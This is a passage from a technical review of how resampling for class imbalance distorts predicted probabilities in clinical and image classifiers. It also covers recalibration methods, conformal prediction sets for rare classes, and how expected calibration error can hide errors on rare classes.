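Suppose 2% of patients have the event, so there are 49 non-events for each event. Take 1,000 patients whose true risk is 5%. Of these, 50 have the event and 950 don't. Undersampling to a 1:1 ratio keeps all 50 events but one in 49 of the non-events, or about 19. In the new training set, 50 of these 69 patients have the event, so a model that learns the frequencies correctly gives them a risk of 72%. Oversampling to the same ratio also gives 72%, because it turns the 50 events into 2,450 and keeps the 950 non-events.

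Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015), in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, derive the general formula. If $p$ is the true risk and $\beta$ the share of non-events that undersampling keeps, the risk in the resampled data is

$$p_s=\frac{p}{p+\beta(1-p)}.$$

The odds, $p/(1-p)$, are therefore multiplied by $1/\beta$, which is 49 in the example:

| True risk | Risk after balancing a 2% outcome |
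|---|---|
| 1% | 33% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 5% | 72% |
| 20% | 92% |
| 50% | 98% |

A milder resampling ratio inflates the predicted risks less. Raising the event's share from 2% to 20% multiplies the predicted odds by about 12, so a predicted risk of 5% becomes 39%.

Solving the formula for $p$ gives the inverse correction:

$$p=\frac{\beta p_s}{\beta p_s-p_s+1}.$$

With $\beta=1/49$, the correction turns 72% back into 5%. It is the two-class case of Bayes' correction for a new class mix, which assumes label shift, and random undersampling satisfies that assumption. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015) studied the bias from undersampling analytically and experimentally in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*.

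Balancing multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so it doesn't change the order of the patients. The AUC, the usual measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the event gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Because the AUC depends only on order, it can't reveal that the risks are inflated. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions with and without a correction for this inflation, in simulations and in data from a large stroke trial. The corrected predictions were generally better calibrated and had the same AUC.

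### Logistic regression and ovarian cancer

Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested the three methods with logistic regression in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. Logistic regression computes one logit from a weighted sum of a patient's features. In their case study, the models predict whether an ovarian tumour is malignant from the woman's age and two features of the tumour. They trained on 2,695 women, 19.2% of whom had a malignant tumour, and tested on 674 others.

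Their main measure is the calibration intercept, the constant that has to be added to every logit to make the predicted risks right on average. It is zero for a model without such an error and negative if the risks are too high. Balancing multiplies the odds by 2,177/518, or 4.2, so the expected intercept is −log 4.2, or −1.44. The results of van den Goorbergh and colleagues for ordinary logistic regression are close to that:

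| Training data | Calibration intercept | AUC | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.06 | 0.79 | 50% | 31% | 96% |
| Original | 0.06 | 0.79 | 19.2% | 71% | 76% |
| Undersampled | −1.50 | 0.79 | 50% | 71% | 74% |
| Oversampled | −1.37 | 0.80 | 50% | 70% | 77% |
| SMOTE | −1.32 | 0.79 | 50% | 69% | 78% |

(Sensitivity is the share of malignant tumours above the threshold, and specificity the share of benign ones below it.)

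Such inflated risks can lead to overtreatment. Suppose a doctor refers women to a specialist centre if their risk is at least 30%. With the odds inflated 4.2 times, a woman whose true risk is 9% would reach that threshold. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also computed net benefit, which subtracts a penalty for unnecessary referrals from the number of cancers found. At thresholds of 30% or more, it was negative for the resampled models, so referring nobody would have been better than using them.

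The same pattern appeared in 24 simulated scenarios, each repeated 2,000 times, with 3 to 24 features and an event share of 30%, 10% or 1%. Without resampling, the median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. With resampling, they were about −0.7, −2.1 and −4.5 or lower for the three event shares, compared with −0.85, −2.20 and −4.60 from the odds formula. Resampling never raised the median AUC.

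Undersampling also made models worse at ranking patients by risk when events were scarce. A training set of 2,500 patients with a 1% event share shrinks to about 25 events and 25 non-events. With 24 features, the two groups were perfectly separable in 62% of the runs, so logistic regression had no finite optimal weights. The median AUC was 0.59 after undersampling, compared with 0.69 on the original data.

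### Machine-learning models

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, extended the simulations to more flexible models. They combined six algorithms with five treatments of the data: no correction, undersampling, oversampling, SMOTE, and SMOTE followed by removing examples whose class differs from that of most of their neighbours. The algorithms included logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests (which average many decision trees) and XGBoost (which adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors). They tested all 30 combinations in 18 scenarios, in which 50%, 20% or 2% of cases had the event.

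When the classes were already equal, undersampling and SMOTE did little harm, as we'd expect if the change in class mix is the cause. When the minority class made up 20% of the data, the four algorithms above were well calibrated without resampling, and nearly every form of resampling made the predicted risks too high. At 2%, even the models trained on the original data had unstable calibration curves, but only their curves were right on average.

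Carriero and colleagues then recalibrated every model by adding one constant to its logits. This removes the average overestimate but can't correct risks that are too spread out. The calibration slope measures that spread. It is the number by which the logits should be multiplied, and a value below 1 means the risks are too extreme. At a 20% event share, the slope for XGBoost was 0.79 on the original data, 0.41 with SMOTE and 0.33 with oversampling. With a slope of 0.33 and no other error, a predicted risk of 95% should be about 73%. They conclude that recalibration can't always repair the damage, but this applies to their one-constant method, and a method that also rescales the logits could repair more.

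Random forests with oversampling were an exception and often stayed well calibrated in the simulations. The researchers don't explain why, but a likely reason is that extra copies of a patient needn't change the probabilities a tree stores. If a tree keeps splitting until each of its final groups, or leaves, contains only one class, the leaf around an event gives a risk of 100% whether it holds one copy of that patient or 49. The exception didn't hold in their case study, where models predicted death within 90 days of admission to intensive care. They trained the models on 976 patients and tested them on 33,122, and every model with any form of rebalancing overestimated the risk.

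### Ten clinical datasets

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in ten real prediction tasks with 605,842 patients in total. They invited the developers of several published models to retrain them, changing only the class balance of the training data. The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks, and the test data kept their natural class balance.

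The AUC barely changed. The typical difference was −0.002 with oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE. Brier scores, here the mean squared error of the predicted risk, worsened by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. The odds formula predicts much of the damage. In five of the tasks, undersampling had these effects:

| Prediction and model | Share with outcome | Expected intercept | Measured intercept | AUC, before and after | Brier score, before and after |
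|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease (logistic regression) | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | 0.76, 0.75 | 0.089, 0.212 |
| Self-reported diabetes (neural network) | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | 0.83, 0.82 | 0.098, 0.183 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes (XGBoost) | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | 0.83, 0.83 | 0.027, 0.184 |
| Death within 48 hours (gradient boosting) | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | 0.89, 0.88 | 0.034, 0.155 |
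| Survival of sepsis (gradient boosting) | 92.6% | +2.53 | +2.54 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.067, 0.226 |

The expected values assume that the model had no error before undersampling. For coronary artery disease, predicting a risk of 11.1% for every patient would score 0.099, so the undersampled model's probabilities were much worse than a constant guess. The sepsis model has a positive intercept because it predicts survival, the common outcome. Balancing made the model underestimate survival, and at this intercept it would typically give a patient with a 95% chance of surviving a prediction of about 60%.

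Not every result fits the pattern. For predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, undersampling raised the AUC of a random forest from 0.88 to 0.91, although the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. For cardiovascular death, the model trained on the original data already had an intercept of −3.30, about what balancing would produce. Its training may have weighted the classes equally, in which case it isn't a fair baseline. Andersen and colleagues tested only 1:1 ratios, so their figures don't show how much harm a milder correction does.

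### Tree ensembles and a very small training set

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured ECE directly, comparing the predicted probability of the rarer class with its frequency in ten bins. The study used random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets, with ten repetitions of five-fold cross-validation. The average ECEs were:

| Training | Average ECE | ECE at a 70:1 ratio |
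|---|---|---|
| No resampling | 5.2% | 0.8% |
| Class weights in the loss | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| SMOTE | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| Oversampling | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Undersampling | 18.6% | 39.5% |

Because class weights had little effect, Liu concludes that the harm comes from altering the data, not from rebalancing the loss. But flexible trees can fit their training examples almost perfectly, and then weights and duplicated examples change little. In logistic regression, class weights have the same effect on the odds as oversampling.

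The dataset with the 70:1 ratio has only 34 examples of the rarer class, so undersampling leaves about 50 training examples. As a control, Liu trained a random forest on a balanced random sample of the same size. Its ECE was 39.7%, almost the same as with undersampling. Liu attributes most of the miscalibration to the tiny training set.

The control doesn't support that conclusion, because its sample was also balanced and so changed the class mix in the same way as undersampling. That change alone could explain the whole increase. A model that had learned only that the classes were equally common would give everyone a 50% probability of belonging to the rarer class. Since 1.4% actually do, its ECE would be 48.6%. To separate the two causes, one could apply the inverse correction to the undersampled model and see how much error remains. Undersampling also raised the average ECE on the other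 four datasets, from 6.3% to 13.4%.

Liu applied the inverse correction after SMOTE. With gradient boosting, the average ECE rose from 9.0% to 9.6%, and on census data it rose from 3.5% to 8.2%. Liu attributes this to SMOTE changing the distribution within the rarer class, which violates the formula's assumption. The artificial examples lie between real ones, so SMOTE need not raise everyone's odds by the full factor, and dividing by that factor can then make the probabilities too low. Recalibrating with held-out labels reduced the error.

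### Moving the threshold instead

The case for rebalancing is strongest when only the final decision matters. If software gives only a yes or no at a fixed threshold of 50%, rebalancing can make a useless classifier useful. In the simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues with a 1% event share, models trained on the original data typically detected no events at that threshold, because hardly any patient had a risk that high. *Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models* (Abdelhay, Shatnawi and colleagues, 2025) also describes imbalance as a cause of low sensitivity, but adds that the evidence on when corrections help is scattered.

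Lowering the classification threshold has the same effect as resampling, but doesn't distort the probabilities. A 50% risk in balanced data corresponds to a risk equal to the event's share of the original data, which is 19.2% for the ovarian tumours. At that threshold, the original model had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 76%, nearly the same as the resampled models at 50%.

The right threshold also depends on how many false alarms are acceptable. Treating everyone above a 10% risk makes sense if one missed case is as bad as nine unnecessary treatments. Balancing the training data for an outcome that affects 2% of patients, then keeping the 50% threshold, amounts to treating everyone above a 2% risk. This means accepting 49 unnecessary treatments for each case found. The 49 comes from the rarity of the disease, not from the harm of the treatment or of missing a case. With calibrated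 risks, doctors can choose their own threshold and change it later.

Rebalancing would have a real advantage if it improved the ranking of patients, which no threshold can do. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues show how this could happen. Balancing a 2% outcome turns risks of 1% and 2% into 33% and 50%, so a model is less likely to put them in the wrong order if its errors stay the same size. But a smaller training set makes the errors larger. They find that undersampling improves the ranking of two similar risks near $p$ when

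$$\frac{\beta}{(p+\beta(1-p))^2}>\sqrt{\frac{\nu_s}{\nu}}.$$

The left side is how much undersampling stretches the difference between the risks, and the right side is how much it increases the standard deviation of the errors. Here $\nu$ and $\nu_s$ are the variances of the errors before and after undersampling. With $\beta=1/49$, undersampling stretches differences about 22-fold near a risk of 1% but shrinks them above 12.5%. In a simulation with 5% positive examples, the condition held at 89% of the test points. At those points, the rank correlation between estimated and true probabilities rose from 0.30 to 0.75 after full balancing.

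The argument assumes errors of the same size at every probability. But logistic regression estimates logits, and balancing only adds a constant to them, so the differences between them stay the same. This may be why van den Goorbergh and colleagues found no improvement. Balancing does help some other algorithms. In simulations by Carriero and colleagues with a 2% event share, undersampling raised the AUC of support vector machines from 0.71 to 0.84 and of random forests from 0.78 to 0.82. But logistic regression reached 0.84 on the original data, so switching to it worked just as well as undersampling.

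### Are the original probabilities too low?

By contrast, Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, found that models trained on the original data without correction systematically underestimate the probabilities of minority examples, even when they seem well calibrated overall. They proposed averaging many models, each calibrated on a balanced random sample, and reported much better performance on the minority class.

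Their finding concerns examples chosen by true class, and choosing them this way makes even correct probabilities look too low. *Towards understanding the bias in decision trees* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2025) illustrates this with a simulation of rare events in which none of a million cases had a true probability above 6%. A perfect model would give every event a low probability, and those probabilities would need no correction.

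Van den Goorbergh and colleagues object in particular to the use of separate Brier scores for each class in a later paper by Wallace and Dahabreh. Suppose 2% of patients have an event and no feature helps to predict it. The correct risk is 2% for everyone, and a balanced model gives 50%:

| Predicted risk | Brier score, events | Brier score, non-events | Brier score, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
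| 2% | 0.960 | 0.0004 | 0.020 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The score for events improves greatly, but the model now exaggerates everyone's risk 25-fold.

Wallace and Dahabreh also cite a real bias in logistic regression, which slightly underestimates the probability of rare events in small samples. Phelps and colleagues calculate that in a simple case with 500 patients, 2% of whom have the event, the logits are too low by about 0.049, which turns a risk of 50% into 48.8%. Balancing the same data would raise the logits by 3.9, about 80 times as much.

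Even without resampling, a decision tree can overestimate the share of positives when they are the minority. Phelps and colleagues prove this only for a dataset with a single positive case, chosen at random, and a tree that splits until its leaves are pure. The tree labels a region around that case positive. If the case has the highest or lowest value of some feature, one split is enough to isolate it, but the region then extends to the edge of the data and is on average 1.5 times as large. With more features, the case is more likely to be extreme in one of them, and the algorithm will split on that feature. The tree therefore overestimates the share of positives on average when there are two or more features.

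### Agreement with the image benchmarks

Rebalancing lowers ECE in many image experiments and raises it in most medical ones because their test sets have different class proportions. A patient with a 5% risk in a population where 2% have the event would have a 72% risk in one where half do. A rebalanced model predicts about 72%, which is right for a balanced test set but far too high for a hospital. The adjusted three-pattern classifier showed the same reversal.

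The image and clinical models also differed in their initial calibration. The image networks were overconfident for reasons besides the class mix, and much of their improvement came from softer labels. Many of the clinical models had few features and were nearly calibrated on the natural class mix before resampling, so resampling had little to improve.

This explanation could be checked by testing the clinical models on equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome. For coronary artery disease, such a test set would raise the correct logits by 2.08. If the explanation is right, the calibration intercept should rise from 0.05 to about 2.1 for the original model, meaning its predicted risks would be much too low, and from −2.12 to about zero for the undersampled model.

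## Can calibration be repaired after training?

Calibration can be only partly repaired after training. Recalibration adjusts a trained model's probabilities using held-out data, and it often removes most of the overconfidence that all classes share. Errors that differ between classes are harder to correct because held-out data usually contain few examples of rare classes.

### Temperature, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

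Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$:

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a temperature $T$, usually chosen to minimize cross-entropy on held-out examples. With $T=2$, logits of 4, 1 and 1 become 2, 0.5 and 0.5, and confidence falls from 91% to 69%. A temperature below 1 raises confidence. The largest logit stays the largest, so accuracy doesn't change.

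Platt scaling adds an offset $b$. For a two-class problem, or for one bird species at a time, it turns a logit $z$ into

$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(z/T+b))}.$$

Temperature scaling has no offset, so it always leaves a logit of zero at 50%. As Schwinger and colleagues point out, this means it can't correct probabilities that are too high, or too low, across the whole range.

Isotonic regression fits a step function to the held-out outcomes, assuming only that an example with a higher original probability should not get a lower new one. Suppose a network gives five recordings warbler probabilities of 10%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 90%, and the bird is on the second, fourth and fifth. The third recording has a higher probability than the second but no warbler, so the method averages their outcomes, and the new probabilities are 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%. Five recordings are too few to justify raising 60%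 to 100%. A method this flexible needs far more data than one that fits a single number.

### Opposite errors in head and tail classes

On a balanced mix, the three-pattern classifier is overconfident by 29 points when it predicts the head class and underconfident by 16 when it predicts the tail class. A temperature above 1 reduces the first error and increases the second. With balanced held-out data, the best compromise is a temperature of about 2.76:

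| Pattern | Original head probability | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling | True head share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97.3% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| B | 81.0% | 62.9% | 32.2% | 32.2% |
| C | 18.4% | 36.8% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Temperature scaling lowers the ECE from 19.8% to 2.7% but leaves the classifier overconfident by 31 points on pattern B and underconfident by 34 on pattern C. These errors nearly cancel in the ECE because the two patterns share a bin. The classifier's original confidences on the two patterns were almost the same, so no temperature can separate them enough to correct both. Platt scaling corrects all three patterns with $T=1$ and $b=-\log 9$, which is the logit adjustment for this change in class mix.

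### Held-out data with a long tail

Held-out data normally come from the same source as the training data, so they have the same long tail. Chen and Su set aside 20% of CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance factor of 100, which gave them about 1,000 images of the largest class and 10 of the smallest. In the same split of CIFAR-100-LT, about 81% of the images would come from the 35 head classes and 3% from the 30 tail classes. A temperature fitted to such data mostly reflects the head classes.

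More data of the same kind wouldn't solve the whole problem. The three-pattern classifier is already calibrated on its 90:10 training mix, so temperature or Platt scaling fitted on that mix would not change its probabilities, and its ECE on a balanced test set would stay at 19.8%.

Recalibration and logit adjustment can work together, though. If overfitting had doubled this classifier's logits, fitting a temperature on long-tailed held-out data would give 2, and dividing the logits by it would restore the exact training probabilities. Logit adjustment could then adapt them to the balanced mix. This works only if one temperature suits every class, which may not be true of real networks.

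### Borrowing from similar head classes

Chen and Su instead change how much each held-out image counts when they fit the temperature. (Their method rests on the covariate-shift assumption, which describes these benchmarks poorly.) It has four steps:

1. Describe each class by the mean and spread of its images' features, taken from the layer before the classifier.
2. For each tail class, measure the distance to every head class, and give the closest head classes the largest shares $s_k$.
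3. Move the tail class's mean and spread slightly towards those of the head classes. For the mean, the formula is
$$\mu_c^*=\alpha\,\mu_c+(1-\alpha)\sum_k s_k\,\mu_k.$$
4. Weight each tail image by how much more common it is under the new distribution than under the old one, and fit the temperature with these weights.

On CIFAR-100-LT, for instance, the tail class "woman" borrows mostly from "girl" and "boy". The standard setting is $\alpha=0.998$, so only 0.2% of the new mean comes from head classes. The ECEs on balanced test sets were:

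| Training data | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Chen and Su |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT (factor 100) | 21.79% | 12.24% | 12.36% | 9.84% |
| CIFAR-10-LT (factor 50) | 17.36% | 7.65% | 9.75% | 3.99% |
| CIFAR-10-LT (factor 10) | 8.39% | 2.23% | 2.29% | 1.00% |
| CIFAR-100-LT (factor 10) | 20.38% | 2.50% | 9.35% | 1.50% |
| ImageNet-LT | 10.18% | 6.72% | 11.15% | 3.45% |

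Isotonic regression made ImageNet-LT slightly worse, although another version, fitted to one class at a time, lowered its ECE to 7.63%.

The method still divides all logits by one number, so its advantage over ordinary temperature scaling comes entirely from choosing a larger number, and that choice depends on $\alpha$. At factor 100, $\alpha=0.995$ lowered the ECE on CIFAR-10 further, to 6.97%, but at factor 10, values below 0.997 made the network underconfident. Chen and Su compared these settings on the balanced test set, so someone with only long-tailed data couldn't tune $\alpha$ that way.

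Finding similar classes seems to matter less than giving unusual tail images more weight. With $\alpha=0.995$, borrowing equally from all head classes gave an ECE of 8.10%, so about four fifths of the gain over temperature scaling didn't depend on similarity. In the supplement, Chen and Su tried weighting each held-out image by the inverse of its class's frequency, which is the standard correction for label shift. On CIFAR-100-LT at factor 10, this gave an ECE of 1.90%, against 1.50% for the full method. These weights would be much noisier at factor 100, where one or two images might represent a whole class.

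On CIFAR-10-LT at imbalance factor 100, class-wise ECE improved only slightly, from 5.11% without recalibration to 4.21% with temperature scaling and 4.08% with Chen and Su's method. One would expect this if a single temperature corrects the average confidence but not the differences between classes.

### Temperatures that depend on class size

Islam and colleagues give each class its own temperature:

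$$T_i=T+0.1\,\frac{N_i}{N_{\max}},$$

where $T$ is the ordinary temperature, $N_i$ the size of class *i* and $N_{\max}$ the size of the largest class. They found the factor of 0.1 by experiment. Larger classes get larger temperatures because Islam and colleagues consider networks most overconfident on them. The ECEs were:

| Training data | No recalibration | One temperature | Temperature by class size |
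|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT (factor 10) | 18.0% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-100-LT (factor 100) | 32.8% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| Places-LT | 29.9% | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-LT | 8.5% | 3.5% | 2.1% |

The single temperature accounts for most of the improvement. Its success at factor 100 is surprising given that 12.24% remained in Chen and Su's experiment on CIFAR-10-LT. The held-out data could explain the difference, since a temperature fitted to balanced images would suit a balanced test set much better, but Islam and colleagues don't state in the main text which images they used.

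Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, but it changes how the formula's unequal temperatures affect them. At factor 100, if the largest class has a logit of 4 and the smallest has 3, the class-size temperatures reduce the larger class's lead from 1 to 0.40. If the logits are −3 and −4, they reduce it to 0.57. The ordinary temperature reduces it to 0.50 in both cases, so by comparison the correction favours the small class in the first case and the large class in the second. An offset for each class would avoid this.

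### Recalibration after SMOTE

Recalibration can undo much of the inflation of predicted risks in models trained on resampled data. Liu held back 30% of the training data and used it to recalibrate tree ensembles trained with SMOTE. Platt scaling cut their average ECE from 6.1% to 2.1%, and isotonic regression cut it to 2.5%. Both are lower than the 5.2% of models trained without resampling.

Liu didn't recalibrate the models trained on the original data, so the results don't show that SMOTE followed by Platt scaling is better than leaving the data alone. On two small datasets, random forests had an ECE of 3.2% both without any treatment and with SMOTE plus Platt scaling. Recalibration also left less data for training, which contributed to a fall in AUC from 0.867 to 0.848.

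With gradient boosting, isotonic regression cut the average ECE after SMOTE from 9.0% to 2.6%, whereas the inverse correction for the class mix didn't reduce it. Liu hypothesizes that the correction failed because SMOTE changes the examples within the rare class. Another, simpler reason is that gradient boosting already had an ECE of 8.2% without SMOTE, and a formula for the class mix can't remove errors with other causes. Platt and isotonic recalibration fit the observed outcomes, so they can correct both kinds of error.

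### Ten minutes of labelled birdsong

Schwinger and colleagues compared shared and species-specific corrections. They fitted one temperature, or one temperature and offset, on a separate collection of recordings called POW. They also fitted a correction for each species on the first ten minutes of each test collection. For the network AudioProtoPNet, the miscalibration scores on three collections were:

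| Collection | Uncorrected | Shared temperature | Shared Platt scaling | Temperature per species | Platt scaling per species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBP | +14.1% | +1.1% | +0.4% | −1.2% | −0.6% |
| PER | +6.2% | −6.6% | −7.1% | −1.6% | 0.0% |
| UHH | −1.2% | −12.4% | −12.4% | −3.0% | −0.7% |

Corrections shared across species helped on the NBP collection but turned slight underconfidence on UHH into severe underconfidence. Platt scaling fitted separately for each species worked on all three collections and improved nearly every combination of network and collection. However, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel in the calibration score used here, so the probabilities can be wrong even when the score is near zero.

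The shared temperature worsened the score even on POW, from −6.9% to −19.8%. This may be because the fit counts every pairing of species and recording equally, and in most of them the species is absent, while the score gives more weight to species that occur often.

Some rare species will also not call during the ten minutes. For those species, a lower offset always fits the data better, so the best value is minus infinity. Schwinger and colleagues stopped after 1,000 small steps, which let an offset move by only about 1. That lowers the predicted odds of an absent species by a factor of roughly 2.7 instead of ruling it out. Stopping early may have preserved the classifier's ability to detect rare species, but the size of the correction then depends more on the training procedure than on evidence about the species.

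### Choosing a recalibration method

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of dataset and model, and ranked them by how much they improved the Brier score. ECE would be a poor basis for the ranking, because a constant guess of the overall class shares would score well on it. Methods that sort predictions into bins did well on ECE but often worsened the Brier score, since they give different predictions the same probability. Isotonic regression does this too, and a version that joins its steps with sloping lines performed better.

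For more than two classes, the best method overall was structured matrix scaling, in which each new logit depends on all the old ones. With 100 classes it has 10,100 parameters, and it uses penalties to constrain them when data are scarce. Ordinary matrix scaling has as many parameters but weaker constraints, and it was hardly better than temperature scaling, which has one parameter. On image datasets, structured matrix scaling beat close to 95% of its competitors on average. On standard two-class tabular datasets, no method consistently improved on the original model.

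The rankings combine all classes, so they don't establish which method is best for rare ones. If a model is overconfident on head classes and underconfident on tail classes, or the reverse, a single temperature can't correct both errors. Separate parameters for each class could, but if a class has only one held-out image, its parameters will depend almost entirely on the penalties used in fitting them.

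Recalibration can make calibration worse even with more data than that. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, applied Platt scaling, isotonic regression and a related method to models for nine credit-scoring datasets. Recalibration reduced the ECE on five of them but raised it on two small ones, where the models were already well calibrated. The held-out sets for those two had 200 and 264 applicants, with about 60 in each from the rarer class.

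Cavus attributes the harm to overfitting, particularly by isotonic regression. That is plausible, but the test sets were equally small, so chance could have affected the measured errors. The study also applied Platt scaling to probabilities instead of logits. On the standard two-class tables in CalArena, this variant made predictions worse than no recalibration did.

### Pretrained tabular models

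Some newer models may need only a correction for the class mix. TabPFN-2.5, a network pretrained on artificial tables, takes labelled examples as part of its input and classifies new cases without changing its weights. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* tested it on 11 two-class datasets. It was well calibrated with balanced input examples, but its probabilities favoured the majority class with imbalanced ones.

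The test sets were always balanced, so even a model with exact probabilities for the imbalanced examples would have shown the same bias. If this mismatch is the cause, the best threshold for predicting the minority class should be its share of the examples, and in the experiments it was close to that share. Using this threshold raised balanced accuracy from 71.0% to 79.3%, and accuracy on the worse-recognized class from 44.6% to 72.9%.

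This correction needs no held-out labels, which is an advantage when there are only a few minority-class examples. But unlike logit adjustment, moving the threshold doesn't correct the probabilities.

### Prediction sets for rare classes

A botanist may be better served by a short list of possible species than by one name and a probability. Conformal prediction produces such lists, called prediction sets, and guarantees how often they contain the true class. It doesn't require calibrated probabilities, only that the held-out and new examples come from the same source. For a promise of 90%, it works as follows:

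1. For each held-out example, take one minus the probability of its true class as the score.
2. Find the threshold that about 90% of the scores don't exceed.
3. For a new example, list every class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The guarantee applies to the average over all examples, so high coverage on common classes can offset low coverage on rare ones. On data with the same class mix as its training set, the three-pattern classifier would meet a 90% guarantee by listing only its predicted class, because that class is right 93.1% of the time. The list would contain the true class for 99% of head images but only 40% of tail images.

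A stricter version of conformal prediction sets a separate threshold for each class, so that the list of predicted classes includes the true class at least 90% of the time for every class. With $n$ held-out examples of a class, the threshold is the score in position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up, counting from the smallest. This requires at least nine examples per class. With eight, the position is still nine but there is no ninth score, so the method has to put the class on every list. A 99% guarantee would require at least 99 examples per class.

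Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, measured the consequences on Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs with 1,081 species. With a 90% target, the results were:

| Method | Average number of species listed | Species missing from at least half of their lists |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 1.57 | 421 |
| One threshold, probabilities divided by class share | 2.57 | 180 |
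| A threshold for each species | 780 | 0 |

Using a separate threshold for each species meets the coverage guarantee, but the resulting lists include most of the plants in the collection, so they are useless for identification. Dividing each probability by the class's share of the training data is the same correction as logit adjustment. It more than halves the number of badly covered species and adds only one name per list, but it guarantees 90% coverage only for all plants together.

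Ding and colleagues also average the shared threshold with the separate ones. Giving the separate thresholds 99% of the weight instead of all shortens the average list from 780 species to 7.6, and on iNaturalist 2018 from 7,430 to 56. The guaranteed overall coverage drops from 90% to 80%, although the measured coverage stayed close to 90%.

Coverage of individual species is hard to verify on long-tailed data. In Pl@ntNet-300K, 69% of the species have fewer than ten test images, so the counts of 421 and 180 are rough. For detailed comparisons between species, Ding and colleagues used a reduced dataset with 100 test images per species, which left out the rarest plants.

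## When does expected calibration error mislead about rare classes?

Expected calibration error (ECE) can be close to zero even if a classifier's confidence is badly wrong for rare classes, because common classes supply most of the predictions. ECE computed on a rare class alone can also be high even if the predicted probabilities are exactly right, because the accuracy of a few predictions varies a lot by chance.

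### Common classes outweigh rare ones

Suppose a classifier makes every prediction with 90% confidence and is right on 92% of head images and 40% of tail images. On a test set with 950 head and 50 tail images, it gets 874 + 20 = 894 right, so its accuracy is 89.4% and its ECE is 0.6%. On a test set with 500 of each, it gets 460 + 200 = 660 right, so its accuracy is 66% and its ECE is 24%. If tail images made up about 3.8% of the test set, the ECE would be zero.

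These groups go by true class, so the 50-point gap on tail images doesn't by itself prove miscalibration. Grouping by predicted class does. If there are only two classes, every mistake on a head image is a tail prediction and the reverse, so the test set with 950 head images gives:

| Predicted class | Predictions | Confidence | Accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 904 | 90% | 96.7% | −6.7 |
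| Tail | 96 | 90% | 20.8% | +69.2 |

Tail predictions made with 90% confidence are wrong about four times in five. The top-label ECE of Gupta and Ramdas, which treats each predicted class separately, is 12.7%. More test images or narrower bins would not bring the ordinary ECE closer to this figure, because all the predictions have the same confidence and so always fall in the same bin.

Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, point out that ECE also depends on how often a model gives each level of confidence. Suppose head and tail predictions are both overconfident by 15 points at 80% confidence and calibrated at 99%. If 10% of head predictions and 50% of tail predictions are made at 80% confidence and the rest at 99%, ECE is 1.5% for the head and 7.5% for the tail, even though predictions with the same confidence are equally accurate in both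 groups. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic propose a measure that compares predicted and observed class frequencies for each output and depends less on how common that output is.

### Opposite errors in one bin

In the three-pattern example on a balanced test set, the opposite errors on patterns B and C partly cancel because the two patterns share a bin. This affects comparisons between methods even more than the ECE of a single classifier:

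| | ECE with ten bins | ECE with a bin for each pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 19.8% | 26.3% |
| After temperature scaling | 2.7% | 16.8% |

With ten bins, temperature scaling seems to remove 86% of the error, but it actually removes 36%.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, the binned calibration error never exceeds the true error. For any choice of bins, they also construct data on which the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. In each bin, the model's probabilities are far too low for half the cases and far too high for the other half.

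They also looked for hidden error in a network with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet. They recalibrated it with 20,000 images, used 5,000 to set the bin boundaries and measured the calibration error on the other 25,000. The error was about 2% with 15 bins and at least twice as high with more bins. Part of this increase may not be real, because using more bins also adds noise that raises the measured error.

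Narrower bins would separate patterns B and C, but only because their confidences differ slightly. In a real network, head and tail predictions can have the same confidence. When they do, only grouping by predicted class separates their errors.

### Small errors in class-wise ECE

*Socrates Loss* (2026) warns that well-populated classes can overshadow small ones in ECE and calls class-wise ECE more comprehensive. But the error that class-wise ECE measures for a rare class is nearly always small.

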